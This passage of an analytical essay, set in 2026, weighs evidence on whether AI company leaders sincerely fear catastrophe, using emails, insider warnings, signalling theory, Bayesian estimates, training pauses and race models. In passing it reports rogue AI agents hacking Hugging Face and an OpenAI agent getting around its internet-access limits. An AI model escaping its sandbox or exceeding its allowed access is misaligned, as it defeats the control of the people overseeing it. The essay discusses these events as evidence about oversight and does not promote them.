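The emails are better evidence. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other OpenAI founders, told Musk that they wanted to prevent an AI dictatorship, and that the terms he demanded could give him absolute control. Fear of one person or company gaining too much power was therefore common among OpenAI's founders long before Altman wrote about it in his September post.

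These emails also had motives behind them. Altman wrote his while seeking support from Musk, who was already famous for fearing AI, and lawyers on each side later chose the emails that helped their case. Private promises were also unreliable. According to Musk's first lawsuit, Altman wrote in 2015 that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation". In 2023 he threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if its rules were too strict, but quickly retracted the threat.

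Zuckerberg seems to have said much the same in private as in public. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Musk to dinner with several AI researchers to persuade him that superintelligence was far off. Zuckerberg worried that Musk's warnings would turn lawmakers against companies like his. Musk told them, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," but no one at the table could quite tell whether he meant it.

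Several sources say that Larry Page, who controls Alphabet with Sergey Brin, privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and called superintelligent machines the next step in evolution. If the reports are accurate, Page recognises that AI could cause human extinction but does not regard that as a danger. Musk, a former friend of Page and now a competitor, is one of the main sources, so an assessor should try to confirm the story with Page himself.

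### Insiders as witnesses

Employees hear what leaders say in private. Researcher Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within the next decade and his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

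Coxon's account is reasonable evidence of what his fellow researchers feared, but weaker evidence of what Amodei believes, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, but said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He complained that racing would eventually force companies to cut corners.

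Hubinger knows the state of Anthropic's alignment research because it is his job, so his admission that there is no plan deserves a lot of weight. His probability is a personal estimate, and Amodei may have a different one. Hubinger said Coxon was correct, but his period runs to 2036, while Coxon's ends around 2030.

Paul Christiano wrote his warning that week as he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In 2023 he had already put the chance of an AI takeover that killed many or most people at 10% to 20% (SiliconANGLE, 2024). He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). The article also says he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and be made safe, which makes his change of mind sound greater than it was.

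Christiano's view has changed most on how soon to expect trouble. He now puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which implies a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years if the first passes safely.

He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but that he was encouraged by how seriously OpenAI's board and leadership took the problem. A new director has good reason to be polite about his colleagues, so his praise is weak evidence that Altman takes the risk seriously. The OpenAI Foundation also put him on its Safety and Security Committee. Its directors probably would not have done that if they thought the danger was imaginary, although they may have wanted his reputation as well as his advice.

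CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported another insider's warning on 14 September, and Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had said much the same as Coxon at least four times since 2023. But people who think the risk is tiny have little reason to resign over it or post about it, so we can't infer from these warnings what the typical employee believes.

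The numbers that leaders and insiders have given refer to different events and deadlines:

| Who | What they estimated | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023 | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, from any AI-related cause | 10–25% | None |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None |
| Musk | Human extinction | Up to 20% | None |
| Huang, 2026 | AI ends the world | 0% | 2030 |
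| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Ten years |
| Christiano, 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 15% | Three years |

Christiano's 15% may be the most alarming of these figures because it covers only three years and excludes misuse, even though Amodei's 25% is larger.

### Are the warnings marketing?

Huang thinks that AI leaders who warn of doomsday "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", Hong reports. Critics usually suggest two such reasons: warning that a product could end the world also tells investors and customers that it is extremely powerful, and frightened politicians may pass rules that large companies can afford to follow but small rivals can't. When Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before Anthropic's IPO, many people took it as calculated fear marketing, according to Axios.

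Kahn makes a more careful version of the argument. He calls Amodei's January essay "a novella-length marketing message" as well as a call to action, because a reputation for safety helps Anthropic win customers. He doesn't accuse Amodei of insincerity, and someone can believe a warning while profiting from it.

Some of the warnings are older than the companies they are said to promote. Musk gave his in 2014, before he helped to found OpenAI, and Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI safety with Christiano in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. When DeepMind's founders were looking for a buyer, they insisted on an independent ethics board to oversee any human-level AI, and Zuckerberg balked at the condition. Altman's case is less clear, because he wrote his blog post in February 2015 and was already discussing a rival to Google with Musk that May. This history is good evidence that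 at least Amodei and Hassabis were sincere at first, but people can keep repeating a warning after they stop believing it.

Statements that hurt the speaker are more convincing. A company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to announce, as Hubinger did in a post, that it has no plan for controlling its future products. The title of the writer Cal Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* shows how badly that post could be received. Amodei has also named AI companies, including by implication his own, as a source of danger, and called for a lot of scrutiny of how they are governed.

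Altman and Amodei both used softer language about the danger in 2024, when they had more to sell than in 2015 or 2023. This counts against the idea that fear is simply good for business. A cynic could reply that a young company needs fear to attract money and idealistic researchers, while an established one needs to reassure its customers. That explanation fits less well with 2026, when both men began warning loudly again while their companies were worth more than ever.

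The timing in 2026 doesn't settle the matter, though. Amodei published his September essay soon after the Hugging Face attack, which is consistent with the attack having frightened him, but also shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. His January remark about needing stronger evidence helps a little, because he made it before anyone knew of the attack.

The record fits less well with the idea that leaders warned of the danger in order to bring about regulation that would hold back their rivals. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to regulate AI, but that November he said that "we don't need heavy regulation" for current models, and probably not for the next couple of generations. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on the largest developers. A company hoping to use regulation against its rivals would have been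 more likely to support the bill, unless it expected to get a version that suited it better. Altman's resistance to actual rules is a reason to doubt both how strongly he felt about the danger at that time and whether he was warning people in order to get regulated.

Huang has a financial interest as well. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Revell reports that Huang wants governments to rely on existing laws instead of new AI regulation. He may be sincere, and his consistency since 2023 is some evidence of that. But it is hard to find anything he has said about the danger that Nvidia's shareholders would have disliked, so unlike Hubinger, he has not shown that he would speak against his financial interest.

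## What costly actions reveal

A leader can warn of extinction and approve a larger training run the same day. The decision about the run is often better evidence of what the leader believes, because it can cost or earn the company a great deal of money, while the warning costs little. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their training and gave safety as the reason. How much this reveals about Altman and Amodei depends on whether leaders who didn't care about the danger would have done the same.

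### Cheap talk, signals and indices

Cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there was reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". That sentence commits OpenAI to nothing, so someone who would never accept a limit could also have written it.

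The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and listener want similar outcomes. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, so each can believe the other's wave. AI leaders have less reason to believe each other. In the model of racing given earlier, a leader always does better if her rival slows down, whatever she does herself. She therefore has as much reason to announce restraint when she secretly plans to race as when she means it. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about such games in 1990.

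In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal, such as a diplomatic note, has a meaning that sender and receiver both understand, and a liar can send one as easily as an honest person. An index is behaviour that observers believe is closely tied to what someone really intends or can do, which makes it hard to fake. A promise to take security seriously is a signal, while moving a hundred engineers from building models to protecting them is closer to an index. Jervis warned that people who know which indices others are watching will try to manipulate them, and every AI company now knows that outsiders watch for pauses in development.

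In 1997 James Fearon, also a political scientist, described two ways to make a signal costly. A leader sinks costs by taking an action that is expensive up front, whatever happens later, such as mobilising troops. She ties her hands by arranging to be penalised only if she breaks her word, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish her for dropping. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because they can't easily back down.

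A company that scraps a half-finished training run has already lost the money it spent on it. A chief executive who promises to stop if outside evaluators find a certain fault has committed herself only if someone would punish her for continuing. If no court, regulator or angry staff would do that, she can break her promise without consequence, so it is weak evidence that she will stop.

### When an act separates sincere leaders from the rest

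An act separates sincere people from insincere ones if it is worth doing for the sincere but not for the insincere, so expense alone doesn't make an act informative. The economist Michael Spence explained this in 1973 using the example of a degree, which able students find easier to earn than others do.

Suppose delaying a model by six weeks would cost a company $2 billion. A sincere leader thinks the extra safety is worth $1.5 billion and the better reputation $1 billion, so she delays. An insincere leader values only the reputation, so he doesn't delay. Observers who see a delay can infer that the leader is sincere.

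This inference fails if the numbers change. If investors valued careful companies so much that the reputation was worth $3 billion, both leaders would delay and observers would learn nothing from the delay. If the delay cost $4 billion and the reputation was still worth $1 billion, neither would delay, and observers would be wrong to conclude that the sincere leader didn't care.

An insincere leader might also get the reputation without making the sacrifice. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem fakeability, meaning how hard it is to send the signal successfully without doing what it stands for. If outsiders can't observe a company's training, the company can fake a pause in it more easily than it can fake withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

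### How far a statement or a pause should move an estimate

In this section, a leader is "committed" if she would give up something important to avoid an AI catastrophe. Actions rarely distinguish perfectly between leaders who are committed and those who aren't, but Bayes' rule shows how much each action should change an assessor's estimate. Suppose an assessor initially thinks a particular leader is 50% likely to be committed.

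If 90% of committed leaders and 80% of uncommitted ones would publicly warn about the danger, then the probability that a leader who gives such a warning is committed is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53, or 53%.

If 60% of committed leaders and 30% of uncommitted ones would pause a training run, a pause raises the probability to

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.67, or 67%.

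The same invented figures also give the effect of not acting:

| What the leader does | Share of committed leaders | Share of uncommitted leaders | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Doesn't warn | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Pauses | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Doesn't pause | 40% | 70% | 36% |

A warning barely moves the estimate because almost everyone gives one. The absence of a warning moves it much further, since so few committed leaders would stay silent. (For someone like Liang Wenfeng, whose government reportedly restricts what he says, the figures for silence would be much closer together.)

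The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two shares. A committed leader is twice as likely to pause as an uncommitted one, so a pause doubles the odds that the leader is committed from 1:1 to 2:1. A second, independent pause would double them again to 4:1, or an 80% probability. But two pauses with the same cause, such as one badly secured computer system, are not independent, so the second should count for less.

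A voluntary pause is better evidence of commitment than a forced one because fewer uncommitted leaders would choose it. After a serious security breach, for example, perhaps 95% of committed leaders and 80% of uncommitted ones would stop to make repairs. A pause would then raise the estimated chance that a leader is committed only to 54%, about as much as a warning does.

All these percentages are guesses, so an assessor should write them down before learning what the leader did, and then test other values. For example, the estimate after a pause is 55% if 50% of uncommitted leaders would pause, but 86% if only 10% would.

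### Costly signals applied to AI in 2023

In October 2023, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They wanted to help governments reveal their own intentions and judge those of others, including private companies. *Decoding Intentions* points out that companies' motives may differ from those of their home governments.

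They added two kinds of cost to Fearon's pair. Instalment costs continue into the future, and the sender can't recover them. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover them later. A company that permanently commits part of its computing power to monitoring its own models incurs an instalment cost. If it spends money on making a model easier to understand, the cost is reducible and the signal is weaker, because the company may earn the money back from customers who prefer such models.

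Anthropic held back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. *Decoding Intentions* interprets this as an instalment cost that showed restraint, because Anthropic gave up a lead it couldn't recover. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, which seemed to have pushed other companies into cutting corners. Anthropic was a small company at the time and might also have had practical reasons to wait, so the delay is less clear evidence of restraint.

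Toner was on OpenAI's board when she co-wrote the report, and the New York Times later reported that Altman had reprimanded her for it. His reaction suggests that companies care how outsiders interpret such acts, which gives them a reason to stage some.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also warned that signals can confuse their audience and that openness can conflict with privacy and security. An AI company that published the details of its security measures could convince more people that its training systems are secure, but it would also help anyone who wanted to break in.

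### OpenAI's slowdown in August

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, without giving an end date, while it tested the model's behaviour on a smaller scale.

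The triggers were the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be in OpenAI's highest category of hacking ability.

OpenAI wrote that its new security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is a substantial instalment cost, though the 20% does not apply to all of OpenAI's computing. If the monitoring system raises a serious alarm and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. That rule ties OpenAI's hands a little, but nobody outside the company could tell if staff ignored it.

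OpenAI didn't cite any outside confirmation of the pause. It said only that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

An uncommitted chief executive might well have paused too. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, and members of Congress were already calling for controls. Rep. Lieu's office reproduced an article covering OpenAI's new precautions alongside a proposed AI Kill Switch Act. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, so they had investors to reassure.

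Two details favour a more generous interpretation. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its new secure systems first, whereas a company that only wanted to resume building would have started with its most valuable training. It also delayed its largest run until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended, rather than just until the repairs were finished. This delay is therefore better evidence of concern than the two-week pause, although OpenAI may also have lacked enough secure computing capacity for such a large run.

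Altman was also accepting a delay that his closest rival had just refused. According to Axios, Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. But on 2 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused part of its training too. Either Anthropic's leaders learned something in those weeks that worried them, or OpenAI's example made it awkward to carry on.

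### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI paused training again for 11 days from 20 September, after one of its agents got around the limits on its internet access. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the repairs made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

The pause covered training, evaluation and any tool use by the newest models inside the company. It did not affect ChatGPT or the service that OpenAI sells to software developers, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company therefore lost research time but little or no revenue. OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the incident happened and decided to begin a new one with more work on alignment. The computing already spent on the abandoned run was a sunk cost in Fearon's sense, though OpenAI gave no figure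 for that either.

The September pause suggests that OpenAI had lowered the level of trouble at which it would stop training. OpenAI considered the September incident less serious than the one in July, but stopped anyway. The company was under pressure to stop because its repairs had just failed in public, but Altman could have done the minimum by blocking the gap and continuing to train. OpenAI also said it might pause again in future.

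KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. OpenAI gave its own account on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The dates and scope of the pause come from the company, so to confirm them an assessor would need records of how OpenAI used its chips, or separate accounts of those weeks from several employees.

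### OpenAI's postponed flotation

OpenAI has also postponed going public. This could be very costly, because a public offering would raise money for computing and let employees and early investors sell their shares more easily. A chief executive who expected to slow down might want to postpone, since new shareholders would probably object to missed sales targets.

However, companies often delay going public because markets are weak, sales are disappointing or the lawyers need more time. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General may also deter some investors. A delay also doesn't stop any training. Outsiders can verify that OpenAI hasn't sold shares, but not why. The delay would be evidence of caution if OpenAI also cut its training plans, but is very weak evidence otherwise.

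### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company would use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

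No incident caused the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also denied any credible concern about one. This makes the delay more informative than OpenAI's pauses, because a leader who didn't care about the danger would have had less reason to stop.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead.

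The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants a much longer slowdown. He estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

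Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things, and both matter. Losing much of a commercial lead makes the delay expensive for an insincere leader. But if the delay gains only a few days, a sincere leader also has less reason to choose it, unless she thinks better security and alignment for this particular model are worth the wait. Amodei gave those reasons, so his account is at least coherent.

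Other explanations are harder to rule out for this delay than for a pause after a breach. Amodei announced it on the last day of the month pretraining was due to start, so the schedule could already have slipped because chips arrived late or research was unfinished. An assessor should look for a document from before November showing the original date, and check whether the computing capacity was ready by that date. If the chips were available and Anthropic used them for something less profitable, the delay was probably deliberate.

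Investors may also have rewarded the announcement. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, after falling below their offer price the week before. The company is worth more than $1 trillion, so its value rose by over $80 billion, far more than a six-week delay is likely to cost. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. Amodei also couldn't have known that they would approve. But if investors keep rewarding delays, insincere leaders will start announcing them too.

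Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, on top of dozens it had already moved from its core capability teams. According to Constantin, they include several of its most senior leaders in capabilities research. These moves may be the best evidence in the announcement, because Anthropic gives up those leaders' work on capabilities, and former colleagues would quickly notice if the moves existed only on paper. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better, which delayed some launches. Customers can see that a launch hasn't happened, but not whether the model was otherwise ready.

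### The 14-day wait

To slow recursive self-improvement, Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. It describes the wait as an experiment and says it may make the wait longer. The announcement came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, so the wait may partly reflect safeguards that its existing policy already required.

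Amodei proposes that federal law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. We can't tell from this gap alone whether he chose a wait short enough not to hurt Anthropic, or wants a long wait but fears losing ground to rivals.

Lifland considers the wait more valuable than the pretraining delay. He estimates that if Anthropic applied the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add about two months to the first and three and a half to five months to the second. He stresses that these median estimates are very uncertain. For the longer wait, he generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement in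 a model.

The wait is an instalment cost because Anthropic incurs it again with each new model. If it trained four such models a year, it would go 56 days without using its newest model for research, although it could keep using the previous one. The company might have spent much of that time testing the new model anyway, in which case the wait would set it back less.

The wait would be easy to fake. Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier", and a slightly improved version of an old model might not count. Outsiders also can't see which model an engineer in the company is using. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could check both.

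### Embedded evaluators and METR's review

Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with the embedded evaluators it promised in September. The arrangement has no fixed end, takes some staff time and requires the company to give up some secrecy. No incident forced Anthropic to accept it, although Amodei proposed it in an essay that discussed the Hugging Face attack at length. The arrangement also helps Anthropic win over customers and legislators, and may prepare the company for a legal requirement that Amodei is asking for.

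Letting in outside evaluators is more likely than a pause to distinguish a leader with nothing to hide from one who has exaggerated the company's safety, because evaluators would only inconvenience the first but could expose the second. How well it does so depends on whether the evaluators can publish without the company's approval, who pays them, and whether Anthropic can dismiss them after a critical report.

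Outside scrutiny can reveal more about an AI company's progress than its own reports do. In November, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's progress. In a separate assessment on 5 November, with access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

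The August understatement counts against Anthropic because acceleration is the danger Amodei warned about in September, and a company that understates it may apply its safeguards too late. METR's finding doesn't show whether anyone intended to mislead, or whether Amodei knew about the understatement. Acceleration is difficult to measure, and the report may have understated it by mistake.

On the other hand, Anthropic gave METR the data behind an unflattering estimate, and five days later said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This is the conflict between openness and security that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner described. The reason is plausible, but readers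 have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see.

### Acts that point the other way

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice, in ways outsiders can't easily see. A company will naturally publicize the sacrifices it made and not the ones it avoided, so an assessor should list every occasion on which a leader could have made a sacrifice for safety and count how often the leader did.

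Spending plans make it harder for a company to slow down. Anthropic's huge long-term computing contracts will be easier to pay for if it keeps releasing better models. The contracts are strong evidence that its leaders, when they signed, expected the company to keep growing, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to slow down, because the company can also use the computing power to serve customers or study alignment.

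Changes to safety policies are more revealing, especially when they come just before the old policy would have constrained the company. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model that needed to meet the standard. In February 2026, Time magazine reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train a model without adequate safety measures guaranteed in advance. Anthropic's leaders argued that stopping would not help if rivals carried on.

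The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* likewise lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

These changes loosened both companies' commitments, so their later restraint depends more on what their leaders want at the time. Amodei delayed pretraining in November though he was free not to, so the delay is better evidence about him than if the old policy had forced it. The changes don't prove that the leaders stopped believing in the danger, since even a leader who fears it may race if rivals do.

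OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company presents the rewrite as an extension of its safeguards. But it began the work just as Astra approached the highest category of hacking ability, so an assessor should compare what the old and new versions require for a model in that category.

Lobbying can be better evidence than public statements because fewer people see it. In 2023, Time found that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes separate state laws on AI. This was their own money, so it reveals more about Brockman than about Altman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who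 favour AI safeguards. The donation fits Amodei's warnings, but Anthropic already follows many of the rules such candidates want, so those rules would burden its rivals more.

A leader may also oppose a bill because it is badly written. Before counting opposition as evidence against a leader, an assessor should check whether the leader proposed an alternative that would have restricted their own company.

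### Delays that are not evidence of caution

Google, Meta and xAI have also delayed models, but because of poor performance or infrastructure problems. In May 2025, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

Committed and uncommitted leaders are about equally likely to hold back a disappointing product, and neither can train a model in a data centre that has no power. If 70% of each group would delay in such circumstances, a delay is not evidence of commitment or recklessness, and a 50% estimate that a leader is committed should stay at 50%.

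A company that delays a release because the model is too weak may even train it for longer, which is the opposite of slowing down. If a shortage of chips or electricity caused the delay, the leader would have gone faster without it. Such explanations are easy to believe, because admitting that a model is disappointing is embarrassing, while claiming to have delayed it for safety would have earned some praise.

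Google DeepMind's publicity suggests a lack of caution. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei asked for a legal limit on AI improving AI, the company credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini model. This shows that the company was willing to present recursive self-improvement as an achievement, but not that Hassabis or Pichai is unconcerned about it.

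## Testing willingness to cooperate

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI company to stop training its most powerful systems for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it and no company stopped. No leader could be confident that the others would stop, so even one who wanted everyone to pause would have kept training. The companies' failure to stop therefore doesn't show that every leader would have refused a joint pause.

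Conditional cooperation means accepting a limit only if specified others accept it too. A leader's actions while rivals are racing reveal very little about their willingness to do this, so an assessor has to test for it in other ways.

### When slowing down pays

Suppose two companies lead the field, and each must either slow down or race. One chief executive values the outcomes as follows, with the danger from AI already counted in these invented numbers:

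| Her choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability she gives to the rival slowing down. Slowing down is then worth 4*p* to her on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must exceed 2/3. If she thinks her rival is 60% likely to slow down, she will race, even though she most wants both to slow down.

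Now suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 to her instead of 3. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* even if she is certain that the rival will slow down, so she will race whatever she believes about what the rival will do.

These two versions of the chief executive behave identically when *p* is 60%, but they need different remedies. Good evidence that her rival had slowed down would change the first one's choice. It would only encourage the second to race, and she would need a penalty of more than 1 for racing alone before she had any reason to cooperate. An assessor therefore has to measure a leader's preferences and her beliefs about her rivals separately.

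Leaders' beliefs are easier to ask about than their preferences. A leader loses little by admitting that she distrusts a competitor, but almost everyone will claim to prefer a joint slowdown to a solo lead. How a leader wants to deal with cheating is a better clue to her preferences. A leader who would slow down but distrusts her competitors has good reason to demand strict inspection of every company, including her own, while one who plans to race alone would prefer inspections that are easy to fool.

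Having more rivals makes cooperation harder. If a single racing company is enough to spoil the slowdown, the probability that all of them slow down has to exceed 2/3. With three rivals who decide independently, she must think each is at least 87% likely to slow down, and with five, 92%. (Real companies watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent.)

### Two models of the AI race

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Each team values its own safe victory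 at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team gains nothing from a rival's safe victory.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by *d*, and the enmity between them is *e*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. It will want to if *s* − *d*, the value it expects from winning, is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value it expects from letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d* ÷ *e*, capped at 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

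Extra teams usually increase the danger because they narrow the gap between the top two. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, and even about their own.

An assessor can use the model's concept of enmity by asking a leader how bad it would be if a particular rival built powerful AI first and built it safely. Amodei, for example, probably feels far more enmity towards the Chinese Communist Party than towards Google. But teams in the model can't make agreements, so it is more useful for explaining why companies cut corners than for predicting whether they would sign a deal.

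*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield (2019), is more useful for testing willingness to cooperate. They treated safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each believes it is better off not doing so. They listed five things that make cooperation more likely: trust that others will cooperate, large shared gains from cooperation, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that takes advantage of the others, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

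Trust corresponds to *p* in the game above, and the other four correspond to the payoffs. Changing any one payoff by a single point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2:

| Payoff | Original value | New value | Slowing down pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 4 | 5 | 1/2 |
| She slows down alone | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| She races alone | 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

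Real events can change these values. Embedded evaluators could reveal a rival's cheating within weeks instead of months, which would reduce a leader's loss from slowing down while the rival doesn't. The attack on Hugging Face may have made some leaders think worse of a world where everybody races. A leader could therefore become willing to slow down without trusting her rivals more.

### The strategy method

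Experimental economists can separate preferences from beliefs with the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967. Participants say what they would do in response to every possible choice by the others, instead of responding once to what the others actually do.

Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr studied cooperation in a 2001 experiment. They gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid each member 0.4 tokens, so the group gained from each contribution but the contributor lost 0.6. Each person filled in a table showing how much they would contribute if the others gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. The experimenters then picked one member of each group at random and used that person's table to set their contribution, so a careless or dishonest answer could cost them money.

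Half of the 44 participants were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% gave nothing whatever the others did. In an ordinary experiment, a conditional cooperator who expected the others to be selfish would have given nothing, so nobody could have told her apart from the selfish participants.

People's hypothetical choices usually resemble their real ones. Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness reviewed 29 comparisons of the two in 2011 and found no difference in 16, a clear difference in four and mixed results in the other nine. Those experiments involved small sums, so they are only weak evidence of how an executive would behave with billions of dollars at stake.

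The interview question about a six-month delay, suggested earlier, is a simple version of this method. A fuller one would ask each chief executive for the longest delay, in months, that he or she would accept in each of several situations. Three invented leaders might answer like this:

| What the others do | Leader A | Leader B | Leader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival delays | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every American rival promises a six-month delay | 1 | 0 | 0 |
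| Every American rival verifiably delays for six months | 6 | 0 | 0 |
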